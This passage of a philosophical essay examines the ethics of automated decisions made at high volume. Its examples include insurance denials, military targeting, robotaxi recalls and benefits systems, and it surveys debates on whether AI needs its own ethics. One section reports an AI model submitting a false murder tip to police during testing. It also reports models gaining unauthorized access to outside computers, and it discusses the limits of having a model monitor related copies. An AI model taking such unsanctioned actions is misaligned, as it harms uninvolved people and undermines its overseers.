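Cigna called ProPublica's reporting "riddled with factual errors", according to Becker's *Cigna hits back on ProPublica report 'riddled with factual errors'*. Cigna says it uses the technology to check that doctors have submitted the right codes for some common, inexpensive procedures. This is a better defense than it may sound, because if a health plan never covers a certain test for a certain condition, a doctor could examine that rule carefully once, and looking at the next 10,000 claims would add very little.

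But then the doctor has approved a rule without anyone reviewing the claims. A patient whose file contains an unusual reason for the test needs someone to open the file. If Cigna thinks opening each file isn't worth a doctor's time, it could argue for changing the law, and patients would at least know what kind of review they were getting.

It is hard to say how many of the refusals were mistakes. In a letter to Cigna quoted by ProPublica, Representative Cathy McMorris Rodgers pointed out that about 80% of appealed denials were overturned in another part of the company's business, which handles requests for approval before treatment. People with strong cases are more likely to appeal, so the error rate among all denials may be much lower. But few patients will spend hours contesting a small bill, so most mistakes of this kind would never be discovered.

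Armies face the same pressure with far more at stake. In April 2024 the Israeli magazine *+972* reported, citing six unnamed intelligence officers, that the Israeli military had used a system called Lavender to mark as many as 37,000 people in Gaza as suspected militants. One officer described spending about 20 seconds on each target before authorizing a strike, mainly to confirm that the person was male, although the officers knew the system was wrong about 10% of the time. The military denied using AI to identify militants. It described the system as a database for cross-checking intelligence and said analysts had to examine each target independently.

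If the officers' account is accurate, the check could catch a mistake only when the system had picked out a woman. It would miss the mistake if the system had picked out a man with the same name as a militant. Finding the error sooner after a strike would not help him, whereas Cigna can still pay a bill it wrongly refused. A military that had human analysts produce 37,000 names and gave officers 20 seconds to approve each one would deserve the same criticism. Machines make such hurried approval more likely because they produce names faster than officers can properly check them.

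Having a doctor or an officer approve each decision very quickly can be worse than having nobody check, because an auditor who sees all the signatures may assume that someone has already checked the decisions. If the office admits that nobody checks them, the auditor will know to look.

### One false tip

A long delay in catching an error can matter even when there is only one. On July 18, 2026, the AI model Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip about an unsolved murder to a website run by the Philadelphia police. Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that Anthropic had assigned the model to invent and perform example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. The model filled in a form indicating that it might have information about the case. The police knew nothing about this until Anthropic told them on October 7, 81 days later.

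When they searched their records, they found that the website had marked the tip as spam and never forwarded it to them. So the tip did no visible damage, and Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) says this and similar cases had minimal real-world impact. But the company did not know in July that the tip would be marked as spam. If a detective had taken it seriously, an innocent person could have spent those 81 days under suspicion. The formula counts one error in either case, which is a reason not to judge a fault by the number of errors alone.

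When a company's software sends the police a false tip, the company may have to search a vast number of records to find out. A prankster who sends one does the same wrong on the same scale, but knows about it and can withdraw the tip the next morning.

Anthropic had recently carried out such a search for a different purpose, to find out how often its models had gained unauthorized access to other organizations' computers during tests. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), the company scanned about 481 million transcripts, or records of what the models had done, for signs of internet access. It then had Claude review the 9.2 million that the scan had flagged. If people had spent ten minutes on each flagged transcript, the review would have taken about 1.5 million hours, or a year's work for some 770 people.

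The search found no incidents of similar severity beyond the four the company already knew about. An earlier search of about 141,000 transcripts had missed one of those four, which happened in January 2026 and was not discovered until August. Machine supervision is useful at this volume because the realistic alternative is that nobody reads most of the records. It is less reassuring when the supervisor is a copy of the model it supervises, or a closely related model, because both could miss the same thing.

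### Repairing every copy at once

Defenders of automation have a strong reply. If every copy of a program shares a fault, someone has to find it only once and can then fix it everywhere, whereas people who share a mistake each have to unlearn it separately.

Suppose a fault affects one file in 1,000, and a supervisor needs to see ten examples before recognizing a pattern. A clerk who decides 20 files a day will take 500 working days, or two years, to produce ten examples. If 1,000 clerks each have a different fault of this kind, they will make 10,000 errors before their supervisors have caught every fault. The program produces ten examples in half a day. If someone is looking at them, the office can correct the fault after ten errors.

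If nobody checks the program for two years, it will also make 10,000 errors. So at the same error rate and volume of work, the program does worse than the clerks only if its errors take longer to detect.

An operator of self-driving cars can quickly correct a fault across its whole fleet. In November 2026 the American company Waymo issued two recalls that each covered all 4,488 of its driverless taxis. Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, reports that one concerned cars that did not stay stopped when police officers directed traffic by hand. Waymo had fixed that fault with new software before it filed the recall notice. A taxi company that discovered the same fault in 4,488 human drivers would have to retrain all of them and every new driver it hired.

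The other recall concerned cars that drove into closed freeway lanes. Waymo recorded eight such incidents between October 1 and November 6, and three more on November 9, with no collisions or injuries. It had no remedy yet, so after California barred its cars from the state's freeways, it stopped freeway trips nationwide. Another advantage of central control is that a company can withdraw every copy from a dangerous task before it knows what the fault is.

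But Waymo had already recalled nearly 3,900 cars in June to fix their software after at least 13 cases of driving into freeway construction zones, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *Waymo pulls nearly 3,900 robotaxis* (2026). The autumn incidents suggest that the June repair was incomplete or that a closely related fault remained. Either way, every car had the same problem again. An inadequate repair reaches the whole fleet as fast as a good one, and Knight's staff spread the damage with a hurried one.

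Operators can reduce this risk by changing a few copies first. If the benefits office tries a new rule on 1% of its files, a fault that makes 2% of decisions wrong will produce 120 errors in 30 days instead of 12,000. The office gives up some speed and may take longer to notice rare faults, but the new rule decides fewer cases while the office is still learning how well it works.

The reply is most convincing for faults like Waymo's. A car in the wrong lane is easy to see, the police and passengers will report it, and the company loses business until it fixes the problem. Waymo also had only 11 incidents in about six weeks, so people had time to respond between them. Knight's software made ten bad trades in about seven thousandths of a second, too fast for any repair to help. Michigan had nearly two years to respond, but its victims often didn't know they had been accused, and its agency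 collected the fines. Australia kept going even though it had the reports, the legal warnings and the power to stop.

Stopping is also easier for a company whose passengers can take another route. An agency that has replaced its staff with a program may have nobody left to decide claims by hand. Switching the program off would end the wrongful refusals, but it would also stop payments to everyone who was getting the right amount. An office that kept 50 of its 1,000 clerks could decide 1,000 files a day while it repaired the program, but it would have to choose which of the 20,000 claimants to help first.

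## When individual decisions become one operator's policy

When Waymo changed how its cars respond to police officers directing traffic, it changed the behavior of thousands of cars. A human driver at a junction decides only how to act there and then, but the company was setting a policy. Its staff can discuss such a policy for months and foresee its effects on many people.

We expect more from people who make policies. A teacher can give one pupil an extra day for an essay without consulting anyone, but an exam board that gives extra time to some of its million candidates has to say who qualifies and why.

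### Deciding in advance how to crash

In *The Ethics of Accident-Algorithms for Self-Driving Cars*, Nyholm and Smids (2016) imagine a heavy truck that suddenly leaves its lane and heads for a self-driving car with five passengers. The crash would kill all five. The car can avoid it only by swerving onto the pavement, where it would probably kill an elderly pedestrian. Nyholm and Smids think it is misleading to compare this case to the trolley problem, a similar set of thought experiments about whether someone may kill one person to save five.

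In the trolley problem, one person has to choose on the spot, knowing only a few facts. People make the important choice about the car much earlier, when they decide how to program it. Nyholm and Smids think engineers, lawyers, ethicists and ordinary citizens should all take part and can consider anything they find relevant. The group also has to deal with uncertainty, because the car can only estimate the truck's weight and the pedestrian may jump out of the way. Someone who would never accept certain death for the pedestrian might accept a 1% chance of it to save five passengers.

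A driver who panics and swerves into a pedestrian may deserve sympathy, but engineers have time to think and can't use panic as an excuse. They also can't avoid the choice by leaving such crashes out of the program, since the car will still do something. Handing control to the passengers would often fail because people react too slowly.

Planning ahead may also change which principle is right. Nyholm and Smids mention that minimizing expected deaths can seem more suitable for programming cars than for judging what a driver did in an emergency. One reason might be that nobody yet knows who will be in danger. If six people were equally likely to be any of the five passengers or the pedestrian, each would have a 5 in 6 chance of dying if the car stayed in its lane and a 1 in 6 chance if it swerved, so all six would want it to swerve. But someone who never rides in these cars can only be the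 pedestrian, so a policy of swerving puts them at risk without protecting them. That is a reason not to leave the decision to the manufacturer and its customers.

### A million crosswalks a day

Crashes that force a car to choose whom to hit are rare. *Never Mind the Trolley* (Himmelreich, 2018) argues that ordinary driving raises ethical questions too, such as how to approach a crosswalk when the view is poor. People judge this by feel, and one reasonable driver's choice makes little difference overall. For self-driving cars, the choice "becomes a general policy", and small differences add up.

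Suppose braking earlier at a crosswalk adds two seconds to a trip and cuts the chance of hitting someone there from 2 in 100 million to 1 in 100 million. A driver who passes 20 crosswalks a day would have to do this for almost 14,000 years to prevent one collision on average. A fleet of 5,000 cars that each pass 200 crosswalks a day would prevent one every 100 days on average, and its passengers would lose about 56,000 hours in that time. The driver makes the same trade-off between time and collisions but could never observe it. The company that runs the fleet can measure it, and then has to decide whether preventing a collision is worth that much of its passengers' time.

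It would take 50,000 human drivers to pass as many crosswalks. Whether anyone has made a policy for those drivers depends on how they work.

| Who drives | Crosswalks passed a day | Who decides how to approach them |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One driver | 20 | The driver |
| 50,000 separate drivers | 1 million | Each driver, within the traffic laws |
| 50,000 drivers for one taxi company | 1 million | The company, if drivers follow its handbook |
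| 5,000 driverless cars | 1 million | The company |

The separate drivers may injure as many people as the fleet does, but none of them controls the total number of injuries. The taxi company controls that total for its own cars, even though people drive them.

Training the cars to imitate human drivers doesn't avoid the problem. Himmelreich cites evidence that drivers tend to discriminate by age, race and income when they decide whether to yield to pedestrians. A company that copied their behavior would turn the habits of many people into its own rule. Companies could also have a financial reason to discriminate. Under American liability law, damages depend partly on how much the victim earned, so a company could reduce its costs by making its cars drive more carefully in rich neighborhoods. A single driver who did this would add very little to the danger in poor neighborhoods, but a fleet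 could make all of them noticeably less safe.

If a company let passengers choose how cautiously their cars drive, someone would still have to decide which settings to offer and whether a passenger who is late for a meeting may pay to override the safety features. Himmelreich thinks such questions need a political answer, because they affect people with different interests and values who have to share the same streets.

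The company's position gives it duties that a driver could not carry out. It can explain in advance why its cars brake when they do, test a change in simulation and then on a few cars, and ask people who live along the route whether they object. Asking them matters because pedestrians have no contract with the company and can't take their business elsewhere.

Finally, the company has to answer for the total number of collisions. After a collision, investigators may find that the car braked exactly as its designers intended and that nobody made a mistake. A human driver in that position could reasonably call it bad luck. But the company knew roughly how many collisions to expect and chose that number over a lower one, so it has to defend that choice even if it can defend every individual drive.

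### When programmers write the rules

An American agency that wants a new rule must usually publish a draft and invite comments from the public. In 2008 the legal scholar Danielle Citron warned that programmers can make policy without going through these steps. One of her examples, described again in *The Automated Administrative State* (Calo and Citron, 2021), is Colorado's system for managing public benefits, which applied more than 900 rules that had never been open to public comment.

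Some of those rules had no basis in law. The system ended medical coverage for breast cancer patients because of income and asset limits that neither federal nor state law authorized. It denied food stamps to people with past drug convictions, which violated Colorado law, and made staff ask applicants whether they were beggars. Citron found that programmers usually introduced such rules through mistakes or inattention, not malice. A programmer's misreading of the law became policy for the whole state, whereas a clerk's would have harmed only the people she served.

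A memo that set a new rule for every clerk would also need public comment, but people would at least recognize it as an instruction. A programmer who turns "low income" into a number may not realize that choosing the number sets policy, and the officials who ordered the software may not realize it either.

Calo and Citron also ask whether agencies that automate still deserve their power. The US Constitution gives Congress the authority to make laws. The usual justification for letting agencies make detailed rules is that the world is complicated and agencies have expertise and can adapt quickly. In 2016 an Arkansas agency stopped sending nurses to assess how much home care disabled people needed and used an algorithm instead. This was the system that recorded no foot problems for an amputee. Officials admitted in court that they didn't know how it worked and had failed to detect errors the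 plaintiffs had found. The agency weakened the case for trusting it with the decision by giving up its own expertise.

Agencies have always hired outside experts, so hiring them can't be wrong in itself. In Arkansas, though, the people who designed and sold the system also couldn't or wouldn't explain it. Calo and Citron think agencies should choose tools that add to their expertise and flexibility. They don't want to abolish agencies or keep them from using computers.

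This second argument doesn't depend on volume. An agency that didn't understand its own decisions would be just as hard to justify if it made only 20 a day. Citron's earlier argument depends more on volume, because public comment makes sense for a rule that will govern a whole state but not for a single file.

### Why good results may not be enough

In *Automatic Authorities* (2024), the philosopher Seth Lazar gives a more general account of what operators owe. He says that one person has power over another if they can significantly affect the other's interests, options, beliefs or desires, and the other can't do the same to them. Power can vary in degree (how strongly it affects someone), scope (how much of their life it covers) and concentration (how many people one person has power over).

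Lazar thinks computers can increase all of these. His example of concentration is COMPAS, software that American judges use in bail decisions to predict whether defendants will reoffend. Its maker, Northpointe, had to choose among definitions of fairness, and its choice could affect thousands of cases in dozens of jurisdictions. Previously, nobody could influence so many bail decisions without going through legislatures or courts.

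Lazar argues that such power needs justification even when it does good, because it puts people at risk of wrongful interference, makes them less than equals, and leaves them with less control over their shared lives. He therefore asks what the power is for, whether its holders follow fair procedures, and whether they are the right people to hold it. During the Covid-19 pandemic, Google and Apple built a system that let phones warn people about exposure without creating a central database of contacts. This protected privacy but made the system less useful to the public health workers who traced contacts by hand. Lazar argues that even if this was the right balance, public health authorities in democracies should have been the ones to choose it.

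People also need to be able to check who has authority. *Legitimacy, Authority, and Democratic Duties of Explanation* (Lazar, 2022) gives the example of a town that uses a computer to pick 100 residents at random as special litter constables. The town tells only those residents and keeps no record. The next day, none of them can prove they are entitled to give orders, so Lazar thinks the town has failed to give them authority. The town would have failed in the same way if the mayor had drawn the names from a hat and told only the people picked.

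Lazar concludes that operators owe explanations to the whole political community as well as to the people they make decisions about. The community needs to know which rules and evidence the operator used and who approved them, but it doesn't need a technical account of the model. When each decision is minor but the total effect is large, explaining the system matters more than explaining every case.

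One objection is that accuracy matters more than explanation, since most patients would choose a drug that works for unknown reasons over a worse one that doctors understand. Lazar answers that trials can show whether a drug works, and that doctors usually want what their patients want. A prediction that a defendant would reoffend is much harder to test if the judge keeps him in jail. This is a good answer about bail, but it also suggests that an operator with solid trial evidence, as in the Swedish breast cancer study, may owe less explanation.

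Reaching many people doesn't by itself create all these duties. A popular novelist may change what millions of people believe, but few people would say she needs their permission. Lazar reserves the strictest standards for high-stakes power used to govern, which means setting and enforcing an institution's rules. A defendant can't opt out of the court's software the way a reader can put down a novel.

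### Small influences on many people

Online platforms are a harder case, because their influence on each person may be tiny. Lazar gives the example of someone who can slightly shift the views of every voter in an evenly divided country. Suppose ten million people vote, half for each side, and a platform orders its posts so that each of the five million voters on one side has a 0.2% chance of switching. About 10,000 would switch, and the other side would win by about 20,000 votes.

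In work with the philosopher Claire Benn, Lazar calls this "stochastic manipulation". Each voter had only a 1 in 500 chance of switching, and most were swayed no more than they would be by a neighbor's poster. No individual has much to complain about, but the objection is that a few people at one company could decide an election.

A party could reach as many voters with 1,000 canvassers each knocking on 20 doors a day for 250 days. Equally persuasive canvassers would change as many votes, and few people would object. But voters know that a canvasser wants their vote, while they may not know that the platform is favoring one side. The other party can also send its own canvassers, but it can't answer a campaign it can't see. Secretly paying 1,000 people to pose as neutral neighbors would be objectionable too. So the objection depends on secrecy and on one side controlling the channel, and the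 number of voters affected determines how serious it is.

Lazar doubts that users' consent to this, given by agreeing to the platform's terms, means much when they have no reasonable alternative. A voter also can't consent on behalf of everyone else who will have to live under the government that wins.

### Laws that count people

Several European laws already impose extra duties on operators because of their size. Under the Digital Services Act, online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the European Union, about a tenth of its population, must assess each year whether they endanger elections, public health or other public interests. They must also reduce the risks they find, pay for independent audits and give researchers access to data. A platform with 44 million users has none of these duties, though it must still tell people why it removes their posts.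 The Act exempts small companies from some of its other rules, unless their platforms reach 45 million users.

The General Data Protection Regulation also takes scale into account. Organizations must assess the risks before processing sensitive information, such as health records, on a large scale. The regulation's preamble says that a single doctor's patient records should not count as large-scale, so a hospital may need an assessment when a lone doctor doesn't. The regulation covers organized paper files as well as computers, so an organization with 1,000 clerks using card indexes could have the same duty.

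The AI Act, which the European Union adopted in 2024, defines "systemic risk" partly by a model's reach, and the European Commission can consider the number of users when it decides which general-purpose models need stricter oversight. But the Act also presumes that a model needs this oversight if training it took more than 10^25 calculations, a threshold the model could pass before it had any users. This presumption makes some sense, because a very capable model might do serious harm even if only one person used it.

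Anthropic applies similar reasoning to its own model in *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which sets out how the company wants Claude to behave. The document lists scale among the ways Claude differs from a human professional. It also notes that because all copies of a model share the same weights (the numbers that training produces), their choices are highly correlated and consistent mistakes compound. It suggests that Claude imagine everyone who might plausibly send a given message and ask which response would be the best policy for all of them.

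Suppose a million people ask which household chemicals are dangerous to mix, and ten of them want to hurt someone. A librarian who gets the question once can reasonably assume the person is worried about safety, but Claude can be nearly certain that it will also be answering some of the ten. It should probably still answer, because the information prevents accidents and is easy to find elsewhere. If the question were how to make a weapon that could kill thousands, Claude should refuse everyone, even if only ten in a million meant harm.

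The constitution mostly relies on judgment instead of strict rules so that Claude can respond well to situations no rule anticipates, which might help in a case like the amputee's. But this makes the policy harder for outsiders to know in advance, and Lazar wants people in power to follow clear public rules. Anthropic's announcement, *Claude's new constitution*, says publishing the document lets people see which behavior the company intends and give feedback. Lazar called the publication of an earlier constitution a step forward, but thought it left too much unclear about how Claude applied that document. Anthropic also remains free to ignore the feedback, so publication does little to settle whether the company should be the one to decide.

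### Ministries, banks and churches

This may not seem new, since ministries have long decided who gets benefits, banks have decided who gets loans, and churches have told millions of people how to live. In *AI as Social Technology*, an essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, Farrell and Shalizi (2026) place AI in this history by comparing it to markets and bureaucracies, which also let very large societies function by simplifying them. A census category or a price leaves out most of what is true about a person or a product, and AI models leave things out too.

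What a system leaves out can favor some people over others. In nineteenth-century Chicago, traders sorted grain into a few broad grades so that buyers didn't have to inspect every load. Owners of grain elevators could mix good grain with worse grain until the mix just qualified for a higher grade, and they kept the profit. Farmers felt cheated but struggled to explain how a technical-looking system was hurting them. Farrell and Shalizi expect people to have the same trouble with AI, whose categories may not match any that people have words for. The farmers' experience suggests that a duty to hear objections isn't enough unless the operator also helps people find out what to object to.

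Farrell and Shalizi do see a difference at the bottom of an organization. Officials in a bureaucracy adapt policy to local circumstances and to each other's work, and they can learn from an odd case what a rule is for. An algorithm may apply its learned pattern to an odd case with high confidence and give no sign that the case is unusual. A ministry that replaces 1,000 clerks with a program is therefore more likely to get one version of its written policy everywhere, instead of the many slightly different versions that clerks apply.

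The clerks' freedom can also do terrible harm. In Mao's China, provincial officials exaggerated the size of harvests, the central government took crops based on their figures, and more than 30 million people starved. Machines may not solve this problem, because officials could feed misleading reports to a model just as they did to their superiors. Farrell and Shalizi also doubt that better technology can remove the need for political choices. For example, a government cannot calculate how much civilian hardship to accept for a war.

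The objection succeeds against the view that these duties began with AI. A church or ministry that sets rules for millions of people owes them reasons, a hearing and an account of the results. If many such institutions have failed to provide these, that doesn't excuse a technology company. The duties come from controlling a rule and from the number of people who have to live with it, so the taxi company with 50,000 human drivers has them too.

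Machines let an operator reach millions of people without employing many. A bishop who wanted every parish to hear the same sermon needed priests to read it out, and some would have changed it or refused. A company with 50 employees can change what its software tells millions of people, and there may be nobody in between to object. Laws that measure operators by their number of staff will therefore miss some of the most powerful operators.

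It can also be hard to tell who the operator is. If 1,000 towns buy the same program to decide benefits claims, each may consider it a minor purchase that affects only a few claimants. The company that sold the program has set the policy for all of them, although it has never decided a claim. The towns still owe their own claimants an explanation, but only the company can explain the rule they share or count the rule's errors across all 1,000 towns.

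## Whether AI deployment needs an ethics of its own

A company whose program decides people's claims owes them much the same explanations and hearings as a ministry with 1,000 clerks does, so it isn't obvious why AI should need an ethics of its own. Philosophers had the same argument about computers in the 1980s and 1990s, and many current positions on AI go back to it.

### Policy vacuums

In *What Is Computer Ethics?* (1985), James Moor argued that computers let people do things for which there is no rule yet, or only an inadequate one. He called such a gap a policy vacuum. People often can't fill it by applying an old rule, because they aren't sure what they are dealing with. When Moor wrote, it was unclear whether a computer program was a text that copyright would protect, a process that someone could patent, or an idea that nobody can own. Not every wrong that involves a computer leaves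 such a gap. Existing rules against burglary, for example, already cover the theft of office computers.

Moor thought computers were revolutionary because people could program them to do anything they could describe as a series of logical steps. In his view, features like speed and low cost only helped computers spread. He pointed out that pencils are cheap and plentiful too, and that a small, fast electric can opener is an improvement without being revolutionary.

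Yet one of Moor's best examples seems to depend on speed. In the 1984 presidential election, American television networks used computers to announce a winner while people in more than half the states were still voting. Moor wrote that the question had changed from how efficiently computers count votes to whether an election is fair if some voters know the outcome before they vote. That second question wouldn't have come up if the projection had taken until the next morning, but it would have if a huge team with telephones and adding machines had made the projection just as quickly.

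### Maner's test for a unique problem

Maner wanted a more permanent reason to treat computer ethics as special than a policy vacuum, which lasts only until someone writes a policy. He looked for issues that only computers raise, and set three conditions for them. Computer technology must be essential to the issue, the issue must depend on some unique property of that technology, and without computers the issue would not have arisen, or at least not in its present form.

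To show that an issue qualifies, Maner argues that it has no satisfactory analogy. A satisfactory analogy must involve a machine other than a computer, and our moral judgment about that machine must carry over easily. One of his cases is a hospital computer system in Washington, D.C., that broke down on September 19, 1989, because it counted days from the start of 1900 and the number 32,768 was too large for the space that stored it. A car's odometer also runs out of digits and returns to zero, but the engine and brakes keep working, so Maner thinks the analogy fails.

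Maner's test is biased because it accepts only machines as analogies. Even if 1,000 clerks would raise exactly the same moral problem as a program, he could still call the problem unique to computers. But his examples of what is special about computers are questionable even by his own standard.

He calls computers "uniquely fast" because of programmed trading, but electricity grids can also fail faster than people can respond. In November 1965 a wrongly set relay near Niagara Falls tripped, other lines overloaded in turn, and within about a quarter of an hour some 30 million people in the United States and Canada had lost power. The companies that shared the grid had a duty to agree on safeguards that worked without waiting for an operator. The same judgment applies easily to firms that share a market.

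His example of "uniquely cheap" is the half-cent bank theft, which pays only because each transfer costs almost nothing. But a crooked gas station owner could use a mechanical pump that delivers slightly less fuel than its dial shows. The owner would cheat every customer automatically, at no extra cost, and nobody would lose enough to care. We have no difficulty judging the owner, so we can judge the programmer by comparison.

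"Uniquely cloned" looks more promising. Someone who copies software illegally leaves the owner with a working original. Maner says photocopying is no real parallel because copies of copies get worse, but printing is a closer one. Müller points out in *The History of Digital Ethics* that written symbols are already digital, so anyone can reproduce a sentence exactly. A pirated edition of a novel can contain every word of the original while the author keeps her manuscript, and authors were complaining about such editions long before computers. A pirate printer had to pay for paper, but that cost doesn't change what copying does to the owner.

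According to Müller, Maner originally defined the field as covering problems that computers aggravate, transform or create. By 1996 he no longer thought that merely aggravated problems deserved special status. His later view requires more than a difference in degree, which excludes many effects of high volume, including the benefits program's larger number of wrongful refusals.

According to course notes from WelTec, a New Zealand polytechnic, the philosopher Herman Tavani objected that even if a technology has unique features and raises ethical issues, it doesn't follow that any of those issues is unique. Perhaps only a computer could have failed the way the Washington hospital's did, but the moral question is whether a hospital should be able to look after its patients when its equipment fails. Hospitals faced that question before they had computers.

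### New species of old problems

I think Johnson's *Sorting Out the Uniqueness of Computer-Ethical Issues* (2001) better explains why computers cause so much moral uncertainty. She compares the problems they raise to new species of a familiar genus. The problems always involve old concerns, such as privacy or harm, but some new feature makes the usual rules hard to apply.

The new feature usually comes from what Johnson calls the "instrumentation" of an action, meaning the physical events that make it up. Often the instrumentation doesn't matter morally. An essay is the same whether someone writes it with a pencil or a computer. But a customer who buys something from an automated business also creates a lasting record, which the company can combine with others to build a profile of her. Words in an email also remain until someone deletes them, unlike spoken words. People developed their norms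 about shopping and conversation when these acts left fewer traces.

Johnson distinguishes possibilities that computers create from those they only enhance. Computers made computer viruses possible, but a shop could always have recorded every sale if it had paid for the work. By this standard, a benefits program mostly enhances what clerks could already do. It can still upset old norms, because some were adequate only while the work was slow and expensive.

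Johnson doesn't think any of this calls for a new ethical theory, because we can recognize something as a moral issue only by connecting it with something we already care about. She imagines creatures from outer space who look like us but sometimes behave strangely. We would have no grounds for calling their behavior immoral unless it did something like kill a person or amount to a lie. This shows that a new theory would have to build on existing moral ideas, but it doesn't rule out needing one. Philosophers who argued that animals matter morally built on a familiar concern about suffering, and they still changed moral theory considerably.

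Johnson also rejects simply transferring old rules to new technology. Someone first has to decide whether an email is more like a letter or a postcard, and that decision largely settles how private it should be. Always copying the old rules would also assume that they were ideal. This matters for the parity argument, because an office that has shown its program is no worse than its clerks may still have missed a chance to treat claimants better.

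### Five positions on computer ethics

Floridi and Sanders (2002), in *Mapping the foundationalist debate in computer ethics*, sort the debate into five positions.

| Position | Does computer ethics need a new theory? | Is it a field of its own? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No resolution | No, its dilemmas have no solution | No |
| Professional | No, people who work with computers need good standards | Only as part of professional training |
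| Radical (Maner) | Yes, its problems are unique | Yes, separate from other ethics |
| Conservative (Johnson) | No, existing theories are enough | Only as a branch of applied ethics |
| Innovative (Floridi and Sanders) | Yes, and ethics in general can learn from it | Yes, but connected to the rest of ethics |

They argue, against the radical position, that none of Maner's cases is uncontroversially unique, and that a unique topic wouldn't by itself justify a separate discipline. Their main complaint about the conservative position is that it leaves open which existing theory to use. The complaint is fair in the case of volume, since contractualists and people who add up harms disagree about volume, and both can claim to be applying traditional principles. But the two groups would disagree in the same way if clerks did the work, so a theory made for computers wouldn't settle their disagreement.

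Floridi and Sanders propose information ethics, a theory that treats everything that exists as a body of information with at least a weak claim not to suffer damage, and counts damage to information as a kind of evil. They admit the theory is too abstract to solve particular problems directly. It also does little to explain why volume matters. It would count harm to the claimants' files as well as to the claimants, but when an office wrongly refuses 400 people a day, the harm to those people is enough to explain why the volume matters.

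### Jonas and distant effects

The philosopher Hans Jonas (1972) argued in *Technology and Responsibility* that modern technology has introduced actions so large in scale, and with such new consequences, that "the framework of former ethics can no longer contain them". He later developed this argument in his book *The Imperative of Responsibility*.

In his view, all earlier ethics was about people who lived at the same time and dealt with each other directly. Rules such as "love thy neighbor" suited a world where human power was small. Fishermen could fish without worrying about the sea, because it seemed inexhaustible. Technology's effects now spread across the planet, last for generations and may be irreversible. They also accumulate, so each generation acts in conditions that its predecessors have changed, and past experience becomes a poor guide. Claremont Review of Books' *technology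 philosophy and faith*, a review of the book, summarizes the danger by saying that our power to act keeps growing while our power to anticipate the results tends to shrink.

Jonas thinks Immanuel Kant's ethics fails to protect future generations. Kant told people to act only on principles that they could will as universal laws without contradicting themselves, but Jonas sees no contradiction in wanting people today to live well and humanity to die out afterwards. He therefore proposes a new duty to act only in ways that allow genuine human life to continue. He addresses it to governments more than to individuals, whose private choices rarely have effects that large.

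He also notices that Kant's test is only a thought experiment. Someone tempted to lie imagines everyone lying, although her lie won't make them do it. When a whole society acts, the general effects actually occur. The operator of a widely used program is in a position similar to that society's. A clerk who wants to skip a tedious check can only imagine the effects of every clerk skipping it, but a company that removes the check from its software can observe them the next day.

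Even so, Jonas's argument doesn't apply to most of what a benefits program does. He accepts that justice, honesty and charity still hold in everyday dealings between people. A wrongful refusal harms someone who is alive now, usually within weeks, and 400 such refusals a day are still wrongs of that ordinary kind. The argument is more relevant to slow changes. Jonas warned that technological change may use up the conditions it depends on, as could happen if models that learned to write from novelists put novelists out of work.

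Defenders of existing principles can reply that those principles already cover distant and collective harm. The utilitarian Henry Sidgwick wrote in 1874 that the time at which people live makes no difference to the value of their happiness, so Jonas was wrong about "all previous ethics". No one needs a special principle about technology to condemn Parfit's Harmless Torturers. The duty Jonas thought we now have to find out what our actions will do looks like ordinary care applied to larger risks. Floridi and Sanders similarly describe the conservative position as the view that classic theories may need extending but have all the necessary resources.

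The reply is less successful on whether humanity ought to continue. If an act is wrong only when it wrongs someone, it is hard to say whom we would wrong by letting humanity die out peacefully, since the people who would have lived later never exist. Utilitarians can count the happiness those people would have had, but then they have to explain why we aren't obliged to create as many happy people as possible. Jonas may have found a gap here, but it concerns how much is at stake rather than how many cases someone handles, since a single decision to start a nuclear war would raise the same question.

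### Whether AI is a normal technology

The recent argument about AI is partly about what kind of technology it is. In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that AI is a tool, and that people can keep control of it without drastic policies or technical breakthroughs. They reject treating it as something like a separate species. They also count electricity and the internet as normal technologies, so "normal" doesn't mean unimportant. They expect AI's largest economic and social effects to take decades, because after researchers invent a method, companies have to build products with it and organizations have to adopt them.

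If they are right, there is little reason to expect AI to need a new moral theory. It could still need many new rules, just as electricity led governments to introduce wiring codes and inspectors.

Their forecast is open to doubt. Klenk cites research showing that generative AI has spread through workplaces and institutions faster than personal computers or the commercial internet did. Even if AI takes decades to transform the economy, one agency can move a whole state's claimants to a new system in a month, as Michigan did. The comparison with a tool is also weaker when a system does things its operator never intended, such as sending a false murder tip to the police.

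Other writers look for a feature of AI that would justify a separate ethics. Klenk holds that novelty alone isn't enough, but he thinks generative AI qualifies because it invites people to experience its output as if a person had produced it. He describes a woman who confides in an old friend who turns out to be a chatbot. Her situation raises unusual questions about friendship and manipulation, but it would raise them even if she were the chatbot's only user.

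*Meta-ethics and AI* (2026) considers a more radical possibility, that AI systems might have an ethics of their own. To have one, they would need to reason morally, form moral intentions and reflect on both. Philosophers would then have to ask how such systems would judge human morality, as well as how humans should judge theirs. The paper says some of these questions depend on what AI becomes able to do, and it doesn't conclude that they would make traditional meta-ethics (the study of what morality is and whether moral claims can be true) obsolete. These questions don't depend on speed or volume either, because a single such system would be enough to raise them.

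Some critics think that treating AI as special does harm. Mussgnug wants anyone who departs from a field's established norms to justify doing so. *What Do We Mean When We Say 'F*ck AI'?* (2026) argues that the term "AI" lumps together very different systems and makes them look like one unprecedented thing. People then use this supposed novelty to justify liability waivers and delay accountability. A company that dislikes a rule has a reason to claim that there is what Moor calls a policy vacuum.

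Robodebt shows why it is reasonable for critics to worry that novelty will be used as an excuse. A minister who asked for time to develop an ethics of automated debt collection would have been avoiding existing law. But treating AI as special can also add obligations, as the European Union's AI Act does, and the critics' argument is much weaker against those.

### A new theory, a new field or new rules

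People who say AI deployment needs its own ethics may want a new moral theory, a new field of study or new rules, and each of these requires a very different argument.

A new theory is the hardest to justify. Its supporters need a case that existing principles can't settle acceptably, and they must show that the difficulty disappears when people do the same work. *Foundational issues in information ethics* describes an extreme version of this position, in which some acts involving computers have a moral quality that no other acts have. Philosophers already classify acts as obligatory, permissible, good or supererogatory (good beyond what duty requires), and it is hard to imagine another category that only acts involving computers could fall into. A theory that gave special weight to volume wouldn't be specific to AI, because it would apply just as much to 1,000 clerks handling the same volume.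 If contractualists found a better way to deal with one-in-a-million risks, for example, they would use it for vaccines and driving too.

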